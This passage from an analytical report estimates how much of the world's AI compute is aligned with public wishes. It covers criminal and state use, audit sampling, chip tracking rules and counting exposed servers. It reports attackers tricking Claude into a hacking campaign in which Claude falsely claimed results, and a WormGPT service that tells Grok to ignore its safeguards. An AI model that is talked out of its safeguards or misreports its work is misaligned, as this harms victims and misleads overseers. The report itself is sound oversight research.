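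Public lists of AI clusters are too incomplete to account for undisclosed use. Pilz and colleagues compiled about 500 systems from announcements, existing lists and web searches, and estimate that these held only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of early 2025. Coverage was 43 percent for Meta, 10 percent for Amazon's cloud business and zero for Apple. The list included less than 4 percent of Google's own chips.

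Most of the missing 80 to 90 percent is probably ordinary commercial computing. Companies tend to announce their largest clusters and have little reason to announce the rest. Chinese companies may also keep clusters secret to avoid American sanctions or hide smuggled chips. In 2022, China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. A cluster's absence from public lists is therefore very weak evidence that a state is hiding it.

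Governments and universities owned less than 20 percent of the capacity that Pilz and colleagues found in 2025, down from about 60 percent in 2019. That share is a poor estimate of secret use because it includes openly announced scientific machines and excludes capacity that governments kept secret or rented from companies.

### Criminals on commercial services

Criminal use is easier to sort by where the model runs. Much of the public evidence concerns ordinary commercial services, because their providers can investigate and publish what they find. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules since it began public threat reporting in February 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms for it. Like other incident counts, these reports don't include the rate of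 criminal use.

A case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows how little a model's test results reveal about a particular use. Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people stepped in at a handful of decisions. The attackers had convinced Claude that it was helping a security company test its clients' defences.

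Claude was among the most closely examined models, with published test results and outside evaluations. An estimator who applied the same aligned fraction to everything Claude did would have counted most of this campaign as aligned. But almost none of it was aligned with the public's wishes. Most of it was what the attackers wanted, except that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret.

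The campaign counts as logged traffic, even though a state was probably behind it, because Anthropic had the records. Anthropic noticed the activity in September and closed the accounts. Anthropic is the only source for these events, and some security researchers complained that its report gave too little technical detail for others to check.

### Stolen access and private models

Some criminals use other people's accounts. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to run commercial language models, and calculated that this could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. The provider records this traffic under the victim's name, so it may look like a legitimate customer's. A provider that estimates misuse from the accounts it has banned would miss it.

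Stolen access to rented chips leaves less evidence. An intruder can run an open-weight model on a victim's servers without sending requests to any AI provider, and the victim sees mainly a larger bill.

Criminals also sell chatbots that they advertise as free of restrictions, and a product's name doesn't show which model it uses. In June 2025 Cato Networks, a security company, examined two services sold under the name WormGPT and found that one was xAI's Grok with instructions to ignore its safeguards, while the other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Requests to the Grok service pass through a commercial provider, which could detect them, but requests to the Mixtral service might be visible only to the seller.

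Criminals have little reason to train a large model from scratch when they can download one. Most of the models they run themselves are probably publicly available modified open-weight models, which the estimate already counts separately. This category therefore includes only private models that outsiders can neither download nor test.

### What criminals could afford

Criminals' income roughly limits how much computing they can pay for, again at $1.70 an hour per H100e. The analysis company Chainalysis estimated ransomware payments at about $814 million in 2024. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion of reported losses to internet crime in the United States that year.

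| Assumed yearly spending on computing | Amount | H100e | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of the losses reported to the FBI | $0.17 billion | 11,000 | 0.07 percent |
| All ransomware payments | $0.81 billion | 55,000 | 0.3 percent |
| 10 percent of the losses reported to the FBI | $1.66 billion | 111,000 | 0.7 percent |
| 10 percent of worldwide losses, if these are ten times as large | $16.6 billion | 1.1 million | 7 percent |

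The last row is hard to believe because criminals would have to spend slightly more on computing than OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud services in 2025, and someone would probably notice. They also have other costs, such as paying staff, laundering money and buying stolen data. A share below 1 percent seems much more likely, and most of it would belong to other categories.

Criminals could have more compute than this limit implies. Many victims never report their losses, older chips rent for less than $1.70 per H100e-hour, and criminals may own gaming cards. Their income also doesn't limit stolen computing, which costs them almost nothing. But even if all of Sysdig's $46,000 a day per victim paid for chips, it would rent only about 1,100 H100e. Criminals would need to steal from more than 140 such careless victims at once to reach 1 percent of the world's compute.

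State-sponsored hackers may also have more money than their crimes bring in, so their private computing falls under the limits for states rather than the limit based on criminal income.

### Large harm from little computing

A small share of compute can cause a lot of harm. Suppose an espionage campaign like the one Anthropic described needed 100,000 requests of 10,000 tokens each, or 1 billion tokens. At 500 tokens a second, a single H100 could process them in about three weeks, at a rental cost of less than $1,000. The campaign would use about four billionths of the annual capacity of 16 million H100e, yet it could expose the secrets of several large organisations.

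Fraud needs even less compute. At the same speed, one H100 could write 86,400 messages of 500 tokens in a day for about $41. The number of victims would depend on how many people received and believed the messages, not on how many chips the fraudster had.

The amount of computing used doesn't measure how much harm the AI added, either. Skilled hackers could have attacked the same 30 organisations without Claude, though they would have needed more people or more time. A fair estimate of the added harm would compare what happened with what the attackers could have done without Claude, but the public evidence doesn't allow that comparison.

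State systems can also do serious harm with little compute. A model that helps choose military targets might process fewer tokens in a day than an office uses to summarise its emails, but one wrong answer could kill people.

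## Combining the categories into bounds on the aligned share

The estimates so far are enough to calculate rough bounds on the aligned share. The calculation below is original to this report. It uses arithmetic on published estimates to divide the 16 million H100e that were probably operating at the end of 2025 into six groups. The aligned rates are assumptions about how much of the use matches the public's wishes, as approximated by laws and developers' usage policies.

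| Group | Share of compute, low to high | Share used below | Aligned rate assumed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers' customer traffic | 12–26 percent | 16 percent | 80–97 percent | Fair on size, weak on behaviour |
| Frontier developers' training, research and internal use | 16–28 percent | 25 percent | 60–97 percent | Weak: mostly one company's costs |
| Modified open-weight models | 0.1–1 percent | 1 percent | 28–92 percent | Weak on size, fair on how the models respond |
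| Undisclosed state and criminal use | 0.3–5 percent | 5 percent | 0–100 percent | Very weak |
| Recommenders and other internal uses at Google and Meta | 7–12 percent | 9 percent | 0–100 percent | Weak on size, none on behaviour |
| Everything else | 42–50 percent | 44 percent | 50–97 percent | A remainder, with almost no direct evidence |

The table's inputs come from different dates, so it doesn't describe any single day, though December 2025 is the closest. The chip capacity is for December 2025, while the ratio that splits the developers' compute comes from Anthropic's costs in the first half of 2026. The evidence on modified models comes from scans and counts made between 2024 and March 2026.

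The 97 percent ceiling on the aligned rate for customer traffic is close to the 97.5 percent implied by EleutherAI's starting figure, a 2.5 percent rate of observed misbehaviour. The 80 percent floor is a judgement that allows for misbehaviour the monitors missed and for customers who use the models to do harm. Internal work has the same ceiling and a 60 percent floor, assuming a developer would notice if 40 percent of the work went wrong. The range for modified models follows from an 80 percent compliance rate if between 10 and 90 percent of requests are unsafe. The 50 percent floor for everything else is the weakest assumption, because it relies on customers abandoning systems that fail them, without evidence about harm to other people.

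### The developers' internal row

The five largest developers had about 6.1 million H100e. If two-thirds of that went to training, research and internal use, as at Anthropic, those uses took up about 4 million H100e, or 25 percent of the world's operating compute.

Extending Anthropic's ratio to the other four developers is hard to defend. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about half of its compute internally in 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI together had 3.2 million H100e, more than half of the five developers' total, and none of them has published how much it uses internally. If OpenAI used half of its compute internally, Anthropic two-thirds, and the other three between 30 and 90 percent, the row would be between 16 and 28 percent of the world total.

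Anthropic's ratio also changed quickly. It was 51 percent in the first half of 2025, and applying that ratio to all five developers gives 3.1 million H100e, or 19 percent. For December 2025, about 20 percent is probably a better guess than 25. The calculation still uses 25 percent because it widens the interval, and too wide an interval misleads readers less than too narrow a one.

Most of the compute in this row goes to training and experiments rather than to finished models doing a job. Anthropic's internal use of Claude was probably only 1 or 2 percent of its compute in January 2026.

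The customer row has a smaller gap. It includes 0.4 million H100e on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models, but the share used in the calculation leaves out the compute on which cloud companies run Claude for their customers. Epoch AI thinks that counting this would add roughly 25 percent to Anthropic's compute, or 0.3 million H100e. The high figure for customer traffic includes this addition.

### Three intervals

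The calculation counts only the developers' customer traffic as audited. Even that is generous, because most published tests cover how a model behaves in staged situations, not in customers' everyday work.

The interval for language models only excludes the recommenders and includes half of the Chinese and unallocated compute, which gives the 10.5 million H100e used earlier. It keeps undisclosed use at 0.8 million, treating all of it as language model use.

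The interval for language-model inference needs two more guesses. One is that the five developers' finished models used 0.1 million H100e for internal work in December 2025, in line with Anthropic's January share. The other is that half of the remaining language-model compute outside the frontier developers went to inference. The base is then about 5.1 million H100e.

| Base | Size (H100e) | Aligned share, nothing assumed about unaudited use | Aligned share with the assumed rates |
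|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips | 16 million | 12.5–99.5 percent | 50–97 percent |
| Language-model compute | 10.5 million | 19–99 percent | 57–97 percent |
| Language-model inference | 5.1 million | 40–99 percent | 56–97 percent |

The first interval still depends on the assumed 80 to 97 percent for customer traffic. If only half of that traffic should count as audited, the lower bound for all AI chips would fall from 12.5 to about 6 percent.

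The assumed rates raise the floors but barely move the ceilings. The floors and ceilings in the last column are similar partly because of the rates chosen. The choice of base still matters, because it greatly changes the source of the uncertainty.

The next table gives each group's contribution to the width of the interval, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is the contribution without any assumptions about unaudited use, and the second is the contribution under the assumed rates. Because of rounding, some columns sum to one point more than their totals.

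| Group | All AI chips | Language-model compute | Language-model inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer traffic | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 8 / 8 |
| Training, research and internal use | 25 / 9 | 38 / 14 | 2 / 1 |
| Modified open-weight models | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 2 |
| Undisclosed use | 5 / 5 | 8 / 8 | 16 / 16 |
| Recommenders and similar | 9 / 9 | – | – |
| Everything else | 44 / 21 | 29 / 14 | 30 / 14 |
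| Total width | 87 / 48 | 80 / 40 | 59 / 41 |

Across all AI chips, the unallocated remainder contributes the most under both sets of assumptions. For language-model compute, the developers' internal row contributes the most when nothing is assumed about it, and about as much as the remainder under the assumed rates. For inference, the remainder contributes the most without the assumed rates, but undisclosed use contributes slightly more with them.

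That last result depends on assuming that undisclosed use is 5 percent of all compute, the most that untraced chips would allow. At 0.3 percent, undisclosed use would add only about 1 point to the width of the inference interval.

The small figure for internal inference is also specific to December 2025. If finished models doing internal work had used 15 percent of the five developers' compute, which is plausible for Anthropic in September 2026, the row would contribute 15 points instead of 2. At a third of their compute, the limit implied by Anthropic's July figures, it would contribute 29 points and be the largest source of width in the bounds. Both cases apply a 2026 share to 2025 capacity and hold everything else constant, so they show how much the date matters but don't estimate the bounds for September 2026.

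### Unaudited compute outside the three categories

In the calculation, recommenders and the "everything else" category together use 53 percent of operating compute. Secret laboratories, uncensored models and hostile states, which discussions of unexamined AI tend to focus on, use 31 percent. Even if those three were at the top of their ranges and the other two at the bottom, the other two would use more, 49 percent compared with 34 percent.

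Most of this compute is probably used for routine work, and its operators may have nothing to hide. But it makes up more than half of the total, and leaving it out of an estimate would mean assuming how much of it is aligned.

Some of "everything else" could count as audited with a little work. If a company hosts an unmodified open-weight model, and outsiders have published tests of the same version in a similar setup, an estimator could reasonably apply those results. If a quarter of "everything else" met that standard and had an aligned rate of 80 to 97 percent, the bounds for all AI chips would narrow by 9 points, with nothing assumed about the rest. Learning everything about modified and undisclosed use combined would narrow them by less.

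### Double counting

Suppose a Chinese company uses smuggled H100s to run an uncensored model it downloaded from a public website. An estimator could count these chips three times, as smuggled chips, as compute belonging to Chinese companies, and as compute running modified models. If the estimator instead sorts compute by who can inspect its use, the chips belong only in the last group, because anyone can download the model and test it. If a government agency ran a private model on the same chips, they would belong under undisclosed use.

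Smuggled chips therefore have no separate row. Adding one could cause a sizeable error, since Epoch AI's central estimate implies that about 530,000 smuggled H100e were operating at the end of 2025, or 3.3 percent of the total.

The error would also be hard to notice if an estimator calculates "everything else" by subtracting the other rows from 16 million, because the shares still add up to 100 percent when a chip is counted twice. The remainder is just too small. The double count doesn't affect the interval if the estimator assumes nothing about any unaudited group. With the assumed rates, wrongly moving 3.3 percent of compute from the remainder to undisclosed use would add almost 2 points to the interval's width.

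Several other overlaps need the same care:

- Colossus 1 passed from SpaceXAI to Anthropic during 2026, so combining SpaceXAI's 2025 figure with a later one for Anthropic would count about 280,000 H100e twice.
- The Pentagon's classified networks run commercial developers' models. If a cloud company hosts them, the chips may already be in an estimate of that company's or the developer's compute.
- Putting modified models at 1 percent of the 16 million treats some home gaming cards, which that total leaves out, as if they were in data centres. The error is at most about 1 percent of the total.

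### Sampling internal work

A developer's logs contain the evidence that would replace the assumed 60 to 97 percent for internal work with a measurement. Auditors would draw tasks at random, read each one with enough of its context to judge it, and report the fraction that went against the chosen wishes. For a 95 percent confidence level, the number of tasks they need is approximately

*n* = 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

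where *p* is the misaligned fraction they expect and *m* is the margin of error they will accept.

| Expected misaligned fraction | Within 3 points | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 203 tasks | 457 tasks | 1,825 tasks |
| 20 percent | 683 tasks | 1,537 tasks | 6,147 tasks |
| 50 percent, the worst case | 1,068 tasks | 2,401 tasks | 9,604 tasks |

Six reviewers reading 600 transcripts a week, the pace assumed earlier for METR's team, would need about three weeks for the 1,825.

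If auditors sample tasks with equal probability, they will mostly read short ones, and the result will be a share of tasks rather than of compute. To estimate a share of compute, they can pick random tokens from the logs and review the task each token belongs to. A job with a million tokens is then a thousand times as likely to be chosen as one with a thousand. This also gives more attention to long agent jobs, where Redwood Research reports the most trouble.

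A sample gives less information when its tasks are related. An engineer might give the same faulty instruction to ten agents, which all fail in the same way. If the 1,825 tasks came in batches of ten, and results within a batch had a correlation of 0.5, the sample would be as informative as about 330 independent tasks, and its margin of error would be 2.3 points instead of 1.

Withheld tasks are a bigger problem, because if a developer refused to show 5 percent of the sampled tasks, the range would widen by 5 points no matter how many other tasks the auditors read.

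A small sample can't establish that serious failures are extremely rare. When auditors find no failures in *n* tasks, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one task in 47,000 goes badly wrong, they would need to read about 141,000 tasks and find no serious failures.

The benefit also depends on how many developers take part. If internal work used 15 percent of the five developers' compute, it would contribute 15 points to the inference interval. Measuring the aligned rate of that work to within 1 point at all five developers would cut this contribution to 0.3 points. A perfect sample at Anthropic alone would remove about 3 points, because Anthropic has a fifth of the five developers' compute.

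### Location checks on chips

Governments could narrow the estimate for undisclosed use by finding out where chips are. One method is to send a chip a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond must come from a chip less than 150 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip look further away than it is, but not closer.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, an existing tool that can report where the company's processors are (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Even if all of these were Blackwell chips, they would amount to about 250,000 H100e,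 less than 2 percent of the Nvidia computing capacity sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery but hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

It has also given no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The article cites a CSET estimate that such tools are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China but may not be enough to tell Singapore from southern Malaysia, or one data centre from another nearby.

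No US law requires location checks yet. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require them for advanced chips sent abroad. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee passed it in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

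The chip industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's own staff told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and the company didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's November announcement makes it harder to defend the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for a basic check.

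The bill might produce less information than its supporters expect. It allows facility inspections or company attestations as alternatives to location signals, and an attestation would give an estimator little beyond the company's word. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, so a dishonest operator could prepare for them. That version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but both points follow from the bill text she quotes. A requirement that took effect in late 2027 would not help with estimates for 2025 or 2026 unless it also covered chips already abroad.

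Location data would improve the size estimates but not the aligned rates, because a chip's position doesn't show which model it runs. If location checks halved the ceiling for undisclosed use from 5 to 2.5 percent of all compute, the chips removed from that row would join "everything else", which is also unaudited, so the interval that assumes nothing about unaudited use would stay the same width. The interval that uses the assumed rates would narrow by 1.3 percentage points for all AI chips and about 4 for inference.

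### Customer checks by cloud companies

Location checks also miss customers who rent chips in a legal data centre. A US rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, addresses part of that problem. The Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls says the rule should stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting computing in other countries (BIS, 2026).

Under the main requirement described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the parent company is based there. Total processing performance is a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations per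 second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s.

Several companies in the supply chain must check customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the bureau expects suppliers to keep records of how foreign data centres vet their customers, including the customers' ownership. If a data centre can't or won't explain its vetting, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. The rule also covers computing sold through intermediaries, and chips a data centre already has if it later uses them for such customers. Data centres that were already serving these customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

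The limit of 760 H100s is low compared with the amounts that matter for the aligned share. A Chinese agency that wanted 160,000 H100e, or 1 percent of the 2025 total, would have to spread its work over more than 200 data centres to stay under the limit. It couldn't link those sites to share the work, because the rule counts linked sites as one. But it could hide its ownership behind a front company in a country the rule doesn't cover, and the check would then depend on how well each data centre researched its customers.

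The rule may not survive in its current form. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. It previously advised that merely providing computing capacity did not fall under its export regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had pressed Congress for a new law, apparently because it thought it needed one. The House has passed the bill, the Remote Access Security Act, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). If the bill does not become law, a company could challenge the rule in court.

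For an estimator, the rule has three large gaps. It exempts commercial recommender systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It doesn't cover American agencies or criminals in most countries. Finally, suppliers and data centres keep the customer records, so the public may never see even the totals. The same outlet reports that Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. If the government publishes these disclosures, they could be used to check the trade figures.

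The cloud companies' own breakdown of what their customers use chips for would be a better source. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) discuss an international chip registry, compulsory reports on large training runs, and monitoring that identifies the type of workload without exposing the customer's data. They warn that such measures can threaten privacy and leak commercial secrets, and suggest exempting small-scale computing. That exemption would leave out most self-hosters but little of the 7 million H100e in the "everything else" row. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google published even rounded annual figures for training, language-model inference and other uses, those would replace the guesses behind the two narrower bases.

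### Counting servers from overlapping lists

For self-hosted models, an estimator can use a method that biologists developed to count animals. They catch some, tag and release them, then catch a second group and see how many have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the formula for the total:

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *n*₁₂

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups and *n*₁₂ is the number of animals in both.

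Suppose one internet scan finds 1,000 servers running modified models, another finds 800, and 200 are on both lists. The first scan found a quarter of the servers on the second list. If it also found a quarter of all such servers, there are 4,000 in total, including 2,400 that neither scan detected. The margin of error would be about 430.

This works only if few servers appear or disappear between scans. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet almost every day for a year, up to 13 February 2026, for exposed Ollama servers. They found 152,137 addresses in total but an average of only 13,254 per day. Of the addresses, 26.4 percent appeared on only one day, and half appeared on five days or fewer. About 6 percent of the servers changed from one day to the next.

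Suppose two perfect scans, some weeks apart, each find all 13,000 servers online that day, but new servers have replaced half of the first group by the second scan. The lists then share 6,500 addresses, and the formula gives 26,000, twice the true number. A server that stays online but changes its address causes the same error. An estimator should therefore compare lists from the same day.

The daily average also suggests that fewer servers are exposed at any one time than the 25,000 inferred earlier from SentinelLABS's scans, although Xu and colleagues checked only Ollama's standard port from a single location. At 0.42 H100e each, 13,254 servers would have about 5,600 H100e, or 0.03 percent of the world total. The true figure is probably lower, because the most common model on these servers had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the size assumed in that estimate, and needs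 no gaming card.

The two lists must also be compiled independently. If some servers are easier to find than others, two similar scans will find many of the same ones. Suppose that 1,000 of 4,000 servers are easy to find, and each scan catches 60 percent of those but only 10 percent of the rest. Each list then has 900 servers and the two share 390, so the formula gives about 2,100, only about half the true number. *Onions in the Crosshairs* (2017) applies the method to visitors of anonymous websites and similarly has to assume that all visitors come equally often.

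A second list from a different kind of source would reduce this problem. Ten cloud and hosting companies account for 47 percent of the daily observations in Xu and colleagues' data. If some of those companies recorded which of their customers' machines run Ollama, researchers could compare those records with a scan of the same networks.

The method fails when operators deliberately hide their servers. A server behind a firewall has no chance of appearing in either scan, so the estimate would be 4,000 whether there were no such servers or 40,000. Hiding can also make the estimate too high. If the operators of half the 200 servers on both lists had noticed the first scan and blocked the second, the second list would have 700 servers and the overlap would be 100. The formula would then give 7,000, even though nobody had installed another server.
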